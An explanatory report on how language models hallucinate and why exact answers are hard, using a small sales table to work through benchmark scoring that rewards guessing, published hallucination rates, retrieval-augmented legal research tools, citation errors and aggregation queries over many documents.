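# Reducing hallucination and enforcing exact answers in language models

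## What counts as a hallucination and what counts as an exact answer

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call a statement a hallucination when the model presents it as fact but it is false or not supported by the model's source. Invented court citations are the best-known kind. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving such citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier.

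Developers can make hallucination rarer by giving the model documents to answer from, training it on judgments of its reasoning, or training it to prefer answers that graders found more accurate. That is enough for much everyday use. But a quarterly sales total, a payroll record or the link between an invoice and a customer must be exact every time, because one wrong digit can spoil the whole output without anybody noticing. A method that makes hallucination rarer may do little to make answers exact.

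### A small sales table

Consider a company with four customers in three regions and seven orders on its books.

| Customer | Region |
|---|---|
| C1 | North |
| C2 | North |
| C3 | South |
| C4 | East |

| Order | Customer | Quarter | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | C1 | Q3 | 1,200 |
| O2 | C2 | Q3 | 950 |
| O3 | C3 | Q3 | 1,800 |
| O4 | C4 | Q3 | 700 |
| O5 | C3 | Q3 | 450 |
| O6 | C1 | Q2 | 2,000 |
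| O7 | C4 | Q3 | 1,100 |

A manager asks which region sold the most in Q3, the third quarter, and what share of the total it had. Finding the answer takes three steps: keeping the six Q3 orders and dropping O6, finding each order's region through its customer, and adding up the amounts by region. The second step is a join, which matches rows of one table with rows of another through a shared key, here the customer number. North sold 1,200 + 950 = 2,150, South sold 1,800 + 450 = 2,250, and East sold 700 + 1,100 = 1,800. The total is 6,200, so the correct answer is South, with 36.3%.

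This is an aggregative question, meaning that its answer depends on every matching record, as a count, a total or a maximum does. A single mistake about which records to include can make the answer wrong without making it read any less smoothly. South leads North by only 100, so anyone who overlooks O5 will report that North won with 2,150 of 5,750, or 37.4%. Anyone who forgets to drop the Q2 order will also name North, with 4,150 of 8,200, or 50.6%.

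### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

A statement can be judged by its factuality, which is agreement with the world, or by its faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied source. An answer can have one without the other. If a clerk mistyped order O5 and the customer really paid 540, South's true sales are 2,340, but the table gives 2,250. A model that answers 2,250 is then faithful to the table but factually wrong, and one that answers 2,340 is the reverse.

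The word "hallucination" has covered both failures and others. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) traces it from early work on language generation, where it meant text unfaithful to a given source, to its later use for falsehoods about the world and for conflicts with instructions or logic. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses a broad definition that includes logical contradiction. A common division separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an intrinsic hallucination. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", even though the word was in the question. A model that is given a whole sales table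 and reports the wrong total makes the same type of error.

Some definitions of hallucination also depend on how confident the model sounds. Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know", and it is not a hallucination because it presents nothing as fact. Kim and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. They put both abstentions and hedged guesses ("I am not sure but maybe...") in a separate class of expressed uncertainty because a hedge, unlike a confident error, warns the reader. When they audited papers from five major conferences, only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work.

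The same team sorts confident errors into two types by asking the question again in other words or with other settings, without adding information. If the model answers correctly in any version, it had the knowledge but misapplied it, and they call the error a semantic illusion. If it never does, they call the error a confabulation. About ten paraphrases give fairly stable labels. The distinction matters in practice because the mitigation methods they re-evaluated worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

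### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues offer a statistical explanation of why language models fabricate and a separate explanation of why they still do so after later training.

The first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large corpus. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training data and half are random plausible falsehoods, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model yields a classifier for this test: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

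err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on the "is it valid" test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training data.

The factor of 2 is easy to see for falsehoods that the classifier accepts. The model gives each one a probability above 1/|E|, but each has a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test, because falsehoods make up half the items. For true statements that the classifier rejects, the model's probability is too low. If the model is well calibrated overall, the missing probability must be on other statements below the threshold, mostly falsehoods.

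A model will sometimes write false statements when it cannot tell them from true ones. This applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The company's Q3 sales presumably appear in no training corpus, so a model that isn't given the table can only abstain or make up a figure.

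That bound applies to models fresh from pretraining. Developers then train them further, partly to reduce falsehoods, and a model could in principle learn to say "I don't know" whenever it lacks the fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring works against this. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while an abstention earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. For example, a random guess at somebody's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so it earns more on average than abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that has the same knowledge but abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its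 rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a middling answer that contains hallucinations.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose k points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − k(1 − p)

points from answering. This exceeds zero exactly when p > k/(1 + k). With k = 0 any guess pays; with k = 1 the model should answer only above 50% confidence, and with k = 9 only above 90%. Kalai and colleagues run the formula in the other direction. They pick a confidence threshold t, set the penalty at t/(1 − t), and propose that test designers print both in the question, so that the model knows the terms. (For t = 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

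OpenAI's test SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, shows how much the scoring hides. OpenAI, in *Introducing SimpleQA*, separates correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. In the post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company compares an older model, o4-mini, with a small model of the GPT-5 family:

| SimpleQA result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
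|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts the newer model ahead. With a penalty of one point, the newer model scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51, so either would have scored higher by answering nothing.

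OpenAI earlier suggested that models that reason for longer may be better at recognizing what they don't know, because o1-mini and o1-preview abstained on SimpleQA more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. But o4-mini is also a reasoning model, and its 1% abstention rate counts against any simple version of that idea. Incentives look like a better explanation, and developers can build them into both training and tests.

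The threshold rule helps only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that pretrained models are often well calibrated in this sense, but that later reinforcement learning can disturb this calibration. Abstention helps reduce fabrication, but it still leaves the manager who asked about Q3 without the number needed for the report.

### What a hallucination rate counts

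A hallucination rate is the share of either claims or answers that graders judge to be hallucinated, and the choice of unit can change the figure several-fold. According to Aigazine, a news site summarising an OpenAI system card (a developer's technical report on a model), 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The two figures are compatible. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a response with seven or eight claims will contain an error about 6% of the time. Longer answers raise the error rate per response even if the rate per claim stays the same.

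The error rate also depends on how abstentions are counted, and the SimpleQA results above give three different rates for each model. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of all questions incorrectly, and o4-mini 75%. Of the questions they attempted, they got 54% and 76% wrong, so the gap between the models shrinks by more than half. Of the questions they failed to get right, they gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining on 33% and 99%.

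The last version measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, and is close to the measure in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. This measure can rank models very differently from accuracy. According to the newsletter item *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on the test's accuracy measure but 15th on its non-hallucination rate, because it was more likely than many of its rivals to respond with an answer when it lacked the correct one.

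### Rates that developers published in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, uses the answer as its unit of measurement. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error, and records how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The company reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest gains at the fastest and lowest reasoning settings. It shows the rates in a chart but gives no percentages in the text. It also warns against reading them as rates in ordinary use, since the sample consists of conversations in which users had already flagged an error. The rates are therefore useful for little beyond comparing models.

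OpenAI used the same measure for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and again found substantially fewer errors than in their GPT-5.6 counterparts. In late October, the company updated Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the 29 October version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's metrics, though still lower rates than the August model. OpenAI again gave a chart without figures. Replies on the company's health benchmark had become about 12% shorter. Shorter replies leave less room for mistakes, so one would have expected fewer errors per answer.

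OpenAI made a relative claim for GPT-6.2, which followed in November. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a version configured for lawyers made 95% fewer material hallucinations per assignment than Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of 120 legal assignments. The measure counts errors per assignment, and only those that matter to the work. Nobody can convert the claim into a rate without the baseline, because a fall from 2 errors per assignment to 0.1 and a fall from 0.2 to 0.01 are both 95% reductions.

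Anthropic divides the subject differently in one of its system cards, which has separate headings for factual hallucinations, false premises and input hallucinations. A single percentage for a Claude model would therefore need a label to show which of these it refers to.

Voss reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience, an outside test. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. But Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives the model an overall score of only 54 on the test's scale from −100 to +100. The two results are consistent if the model declines to answer a large share of the questions. Kalai and colleagues recommend this behaviour, though a model that declines so often still lacks many of the answers.

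### Structural and numerical consistency

Exactness has two parts, and a system can achieve either one alone. One part is structural consistency, which means that the output has the right fields, values of the right type, unique keys, and references that point to existing records. If a model copies the sales data into a database and assigns order O5 to customer C5, it breaks structural consistency because there is no C5. A program can detect this error without information about what the company sold.

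Numerical consistency means that the figures equal what the data and the stated operation yield, and agree with one another. A summary that gives North 2,150, South 2,250, East 1,800 and a total of 6,300 is inconsistent, since the parts add up to 6,200. Figures that agree with one another can still be wrong. The arithmetic in "North, 4,150 of 8,200, or 50.6%" is correct, but the answer is wrong because the calculation included an order from Q2. It would also pass any check of its form, because North is a valid region and both amounts are whole numbers.

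### A rate and a guarantee

A guarantee is a property that holds for every output by construction, given stated assumptions. Ordinary training can lower a model's error rate, but it cannot provide a guarantee. At each step, a language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities by dividing each token's exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. Because the exponential of a finite number is never zero, every wrong digit keeps some probability, however much training raises the score of the right digit and lowers the others. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that a model that gives every string a positive probability must therefore hallucinate with positive probability. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, but this does not remove falsehoods to which the model assigns high probability.

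Even a low error rate per figure can leave many reports with at least one error. If a system gets each figure right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that a report with 50 figures has no errors is 0.99^50, or about 60%. For 99% of such reports to be error-free, the system would need an accuracy of about 99.98% per figure, which is one error in roughly 5,000. Errors are often not independent, however, since a model that misreads one column may get a dozen figures wrong together. At 99% accuracy per figure, the share of error-free reports can be anywhere from 50%, if the errors are spread across as many reports as possible, to 99%, if they are concentrated in as few as possible. A reader cannot tell from the 99% rate which figures in a report to distrust.

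OpenAI's results on spreadsheet work illustrate the problem with a current model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes AA-AnalystAgent, a test in which models use real spreadsheets and reports to answer questions, such as what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts, so it got at least one attempt wrong on more than a third of them. Its accuracy on a single attempt must therefore lie between 62.5% and about 91%. The upper value assumes that every question was equally hard for the model (0.91^5 ≈ 0.62).

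Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It answers questions stored with their answers in a database, uses a calculator for well-formed arithmetic problems, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system can do almost nothing. Its design also prevents hallucination only under certain assumptions, chiefly that the stored answers are correct.

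Even a thousand correct answers in a row cannot show that a model's error rate is zero. They only let a tester set an upper limit on it, with some stated confidence. By contrast, a short program that selects the Q3 orders, joins them to the customers and adds up the amounts will return South and 2,250 of 6,200 every time it runs on the sales table. That answer is right only if the clerk typed O5 correctly and whoever turned the manager's question into a program left out the order from Q2.

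## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

If a model lacks the company's sales records, the obvious remedy is to show it the records. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does this automatically. A search program fetches documents that seem relevant to the question, and the model answers from them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of commercial legal research tools, compares this to letting the model answer "open-book" instead of "closed-book".

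### How a RAG system answers a question

Since a large collection will not fit into one prompt, the developer first splits the documents into passages and chooses how long to make them. A short passage can lose the context that gives it meaning. Without its column headings, the row "O5, C3, Q3, 450" no longer shows that 450 is an amount, and customer C3's region is in a different table. A long passage keeps more context but covers several subjects, so it is harder to match with a specific question.

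A program then builds an index of the passages. A keyword index lists the passages in which each word occurs. A vector index uses a second model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A keyword search will find "O5" exactly but miss a passage about turnover when the user asks about sales. A vector search handles the synonym better, but the rows for O5 and O6 may have almost identical embeddings. Many systems therefore use both. An index can also go out of date, so if the clerk corrects order O5, the system will keep supplying the old amount until somebody rebuilds the index.

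When a question arrives, the system ranks the passages. With embeddings, the usual score is the cosine similarity

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q is the embedding of the question and d that of the passage. The score is 1 when the two point in the same direction. It measures whether two texts resemble each other, and a passage can resemble a question without answering it. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The tool relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", a legal term that sounds similar but is unrelated. Another tool received a bar exam question about an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. It fetched material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the question was really about negligence. Somebody had to work out the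 legal issue before searching, and the tool apparently did not. Ranking also depends on the user's wording, so the same question in other words can bring up other passages and a different answer.

The system passes only the k highest-ranked passages to the model. In *TRACE*, Hasan, Cure and Sarkar (2026) measured how k affects retrieval from a directory of food pantries. With a plain text index, raising k from 3 to 5 increased recall (the share of the right entries that the system fetched) from 0.40 to 0.44, but lowered precision (the share of fetched entries that were right) from 0.38 to 0.30. A larger k leaves out less evidence but adds irrelevant passages that can distract the model.

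Finally, the model writes an answer and attaches citations. The developer decides whether the model may add information from its training, whether it can open a full page or gets only an excerpt, and whether it cites as it writes or afterwards. Citing afterwards may explain an error that Magesh and colleagues noticed in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool, which sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool adds citations in a second pass and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law, which would leave the statements that most need checking without a citation.

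### What legal research tools got wrong in 2024

A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that RAG reduced hallucinations in the company's Westlaw tool "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues tested these two legal publishers' products with 202 queries. They preregistered the queries, putting them on record before running them, so they could not pick questions that the tools had answered badly. Eighty of the queries were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The team also gave the queries to OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered without any documents.

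Legal experts on the team graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that lacked citations for their key claims. Only correct and properly supported answers counted as accurate. Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers and reached the same verdict on 85.4% of them.

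| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, partly because they answered fewer questions. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

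Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had held. Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, and offered a real case by another judge. That citation is "hallucination-free" only if the term means that the link leads to a real document.

These percentages describe products the team tested between March and May 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on the study, notes that both companies disputed the findings and have since released new tools. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had shown a lower rate. Magesh and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult queries and do not offer their rates as estimates for everyday legal work. The documented failures are still enough to refute the claim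 that RAG had eliminated hallucination.

### Invented references and unsupported claims

A citation can fail in two ways. In a reference error, the cited work does not exist or its details are wrong. In a content error, the source does not support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, give an example of a content error that a reader would notice only by opening the cited paper. A model correctly cited the paper on OpenAI's SimpleQA test but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", whereas, according to the paper, its answers must not change over time.

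Fan and colleagues built their benchmark to catch both errors. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model generates two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge extracts individual claims, looks up the cited works and reads their full text, including PDFs. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of reference decisions and 87.9% of content decisions.

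To save money, the team scored 100 conversations in each of the three citation-based domains and all 200 in programming. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models they ran both with and without web search. The rates are the share of claims that were hallucinated, except in programming, where they are the share of responses that contained an invented package, function or argument.

| Domain | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
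|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search greatly reduced the error rate on average, and halved it for Opus 4.5. But with search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. The best average error rate was still 30%, though the questions are unusually hard and often concern obscure papers.

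For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference errors and content errors separately. A claim counts as hallucinated if it has either, so subtracting the reference error rate from the overall rate gives the share of claims with a sound reference but unsupported content. The last row of this table shows that share.

| Research questions | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
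|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference errors | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Content errors | 73.8% | 51.6% | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| Sound reference, unsupported content | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |

Search removed 77% of GPT-5.2-thinking's reference errors and 82% of Opus 4.5's, but only 30% and 65% of their content errors. In percentage points, content errors fell at least as far because they were much more common to begin with. With search, almost half of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims still had a sound reference that did not support them (last row), nearly the same share as before. Nearly all of its improvement came from citing fewer nonexistent works and getting fewer reference details wrong. Opus 4.5 also made fewer of these errors, and a smaller share of its claims had sound references that did not support them.

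The types of sources the models cite may explain part of the difference. Fan and colleagues observe that Claude cites more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often retrieves research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. A model that cites a paper after seeing only its title and a short excerpt is likely to get the details wrong.

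Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply also reappeared in later replies in the same conversation. The model receives the whole conversation each time it replies, so its earlier mistakes become part of the text it answers from.

### Recommendations from a directory

A developer who controls the documents can organize them for exact lookup as well as search them for similar text. Hasan and colleagues built a chatbot that recommends food pantries from a directory of about 800 in Kansas. Its knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them, connects each pantry to its location and opening hours. When a user asks for pantries in Sedgwick County that require ID, the system extracts the county as a condition that must match exactly and looks it up in the graph. It then checks each candidate's free-text notes for the ID requirement. If none qualifies,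 it fetches the next batch. It asks for a location if the user gives none.

The team tested 16 models on 1,000 synthetic queries, first with an ordinary text index and then with the graph. Both systems use retrieval, so the test compares weaker retrieval with stronger retrieval. Averaged over the models, the share of queries for which the chatbot recommended at least one pantry not listed in the directory fell from 10.54% to 2.12%. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, it fell from 5.71% to 0.61%.

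The chatbot must also respect the user's conditions, since a real pantry listed in the directory can still be in the wrong county or closed on the day the user wants to go. On average, the share of queries for which the recommendations met every stated condition rose from 64.15% to 88.48%. About one query in nine still produced a recommendation that broke a condition, more than five times the rate of recommendations from outside the directory. GPT-5.5 again did much better, rising from 72.18% to 97.94%, but it still failed on about one query in fifty.

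Hasan and colleagues conclude that retrieval quality is the main bottleneck and that better retrieval makes the choice of model matter less. Their figures support the second conclusion for invented pantries, where the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 12.7 points to 4.8, but hardly for the user's conditions, where it shrank from 21 points to 20. Better retrieval did not always lead to better answers either. A graph containing only locations retrieved better candidates than one containing only hours, yet the hours graph led to fewer invented pantries and more satisfied conditions. The test may also overstate the system's performance, because the researchers produced the reference answers with the same kind of strict filtering that the system uses.

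### Newer models with search

Developers can now remove most dead or invented links automatically. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten models and agents, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed, because the addresses did not open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. The researchers then gave three models a short link-checking program and let them correct their own citations. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, gpt-5-nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged.

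A link checker cannot detect whether a page supports the sentence that cites it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models with search. All the cited pages were real, and the team had downloaded them. In 30.6% of cases, an automated judge found that the citing sentence distorted the page or made a claim absent from it. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models.

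Seo and colleagues also asked whether each source was suitable for its subject. A personal blog may be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. They judged 27.1% of the citations unsuitable, and the models that represented their sources most faithfully were often not the ones that chose the best sources. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's sources were unsuitable, but it misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in only 12.3% of citations, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. The HalluHard results show a similar difference between GPT and Claude. This is a reason not to rank systems on faithfulness alone, since a model can faithfully represent an unsuitable source.

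More recent models seem to do better on short factual questions. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly. With its own web search, 93.5% of the answers it gave were correct. In a controlled test, seven model configurations received the same search results. The share of answers that cited a page contradicting them ranged from 1.0% for Luna to 9.4% for qwen3-8b, a small open model.

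Many of the remaining errors occurred when a model answered from the snippets on the results page without opening any of the results. Luna did this in 53.6% of its own searches. On 8 August 2026, for example, it searched PayPal's website, received 18 results and opened none. It then confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Across the controlled tests, answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Models may also open more pages when questions are harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading.

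It is hard to say whether the gap between how often references are real and how often they support the claims has narrowed, because these studies count different things. Walters and colleagues count a citation as unfaithful only if the page contradicts the answer, and each of their questions concerns one changed fact. Fan and colleagues count any claim that the source fails to support, in long answers about specialised subjects. Luna's 1% therefore cannot be compared with the 30% or 50% in HalluHard. Systems have clearly become better at removing invented references. If support for claims improves more slowly, unsupported claims with working links will make up an even larger share of the remaining errors.

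LLRX reports that in *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. The brief cited real legal authorities but contained false quotations. One case doesn't show how often the tool fails, but checking only that the authorities existed would not have caught the false quotations.

### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

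Suppose a clerk mistyped the amount of customer C3's order O5 as 450 instead of 540, and an employee asks how much C3 paid on that order. If the system answers 1,800, it has given the amount of C3's order O3. To find out why, the developer needs a record of the exact passages the model received.

If the row for O5 is not among them, the system never retrieved the evidence. The developer can then check whether the row is in the index and, if it is, how far below the cutoff it ranked. Depending on the result, the fix may be a new index, longer passages, a keyword search for order numbers or a larger k. A better language model will not help much, except perhaps by writing better search queries.

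If the model received the row for O5 and still answered 1,800, it misread the evidence. To separate failures to find the evidence from failures to read it correctly, Walters and colleagues put the correct page directly into the prompt. When models had to find the page among search results, gemma-4-31b endorsed an outdated sports claim in 14 of 50 cases and gpt-oss-20b in 11 of 47. With the page in the prompt, they did so in 0 of 50 and 1 of 50, so nearly all of their errors came from failing to find the page. Qwen3-8b improved only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so about half of its errors remained even with the page in the prompt.

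Walters and colleagues also measured how strongly each layer, or stage of computation, in three models favoured a player's old or new club. When qwen3-8b failed, some of its upper layers favoured the new club, but the last few favoured the old one. The retrieved page had therefore influenced the model, but not enough to change its answer. This pattern accompanies the error but may not cause it. Repeating the full question after each page the model opens may help, as it corrected 41 of 157 failed answers on a related task.

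If the system answers 450, it has retrieved and read the table correctly, but the table is wrong. Tests of retrieval or reading can't detect this error because the answer matches the evidence. Somebody has to compare the table with an independent record, such as the customer's bank transfer. Outdated documents cause a similar problem. Lexis+ AI once applied a legal test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It had relied on a case that was still valid but described the old test.

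The three legal tools in the study by Magesh and colleagues failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively (a hallucination can have several causes). LexisNexis would presumably have gained most from better search, and Westlaw from a model that made fewer errors in interpreting the results. The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which excerpts reached the model, so they couldn't always identify the cause. For example, when Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines, either the excerpt lacked the key information or the model failed to use it. A company that builds its own system can avoid this uncertainty by logging the excerpts.

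Correct answers are also worth checking against their cited sources occasionally, because a model may produce the right answer from its training and cite a source that does not support it. The same system will then fail on a question whose answer it did not learn in training.

### When grounding should come first

Retrieval is a strong first choice when the answer is in a document that the model has not learned. Training cannot supply last week's sales, and it would be an expensive way to correct one order. Retrieval can use the new figure as soon as it is in the index. On short public facts, retrieval raised Luna's accuracy from under 25% to over 90%. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with web search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini scored 22% without it. The food pantry results suggest that good retrieval also makes small, cheap models much less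 likely to invent an entry.

Retrieval also lets readers check an answer against its source. An employee who doubts a figure can open the cited record instead of investigating from scratch. This is more useful when the source is short. Checking one order takes seconds, but the annotators for HalluHard needed around ten hours to check some 120 claims about research papers, because they first had to understand the papers. If nobody checks, citations may make matters worse by making unsupported claims look authoritative.

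None of these results comes close to a guarantee, because the model still writes the answer and can depart from the retrieved passage at any point. For a question about a single order, a developer can reduce that risk by having ordinary software copy the amount from the record instead of having the model write it. The manager's question about the best region in Q3 is harder because the answer depends on six orders and the customer table. A system that fetches the five best-matching orders must omit at least one of the six. If it omits only O5, even a model that reads the other five perfectly will wrongly report North as the best region.

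## Counting, totalling and joining facts spread over many documents

Suppose the company has no sales table, only an invoice for each of its seven orders and a file for each customer that lists the customer's region. If a RAG system fetches everything the manager's question needs except invoice O5, the model's answer will be that North sold 2,150, South 1,800 and East 1,800, so North led with 37.4% of the 5,750 total.

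Every amount in this answer matches an invoice, every region matches a customer file, and the sums are right. A reader who opens all the citations will find nothing wrong, because the error comes from an invoice the answer doesn't cite. The answer also assumes, without saying so, that there were no other Q3 orders, which none of the five invoices can support.

Missing any one of the six invoices gives the wrong share. Missing O3 or O5 also gives the wrong region.

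### Why fetching more passages does not solve the problem

A search program ranks documents by relevance, but a total needs every document that meets a condition. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, describe the difference as "find all" versus "find one". They define the correct answer to a question q over a collection C as

Ans(q, C) = ⋃ Ans(q, c), taken over every passage c in C

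where Ans(q, c) is the set of matching items in one passage. If m documents match and the system reads only k of them, it can find at most k/m of the matches, which is 83% for five invoices out of six.

Raising k lifts this ceiling, but k must be large enough to include the lowest-ranked match, and nobody knows that match's rank beforehand. The Q2 invoice O6 resembles the manager's question about as closely as O5 does and may rank above it. With k = 7, the system is certain to get all the invoices, but only because it reads everything, so the ranking no longer matters.

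Letting the model search repeatedly can still miss evidence, because the model may stop too early. Zhu and colleagues asked several systems how many papers in a collection apply to the legal domain. Ordinary RAG missed a relevant passage because its wording differed too much from the question's. Another system that alternates between searching and reasoning stopped after finding only part of the evidence.

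### How much evidence retrieval misses

Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark of such questions, AGGBench, from 45 research papers. They added unrelated documents until only about 1% of the 16,294 passages contained evidence. With GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, ordinary RAG retrieved 0.8% of the evidence passages, and the best of the other existing systems retrieved 9.2%.

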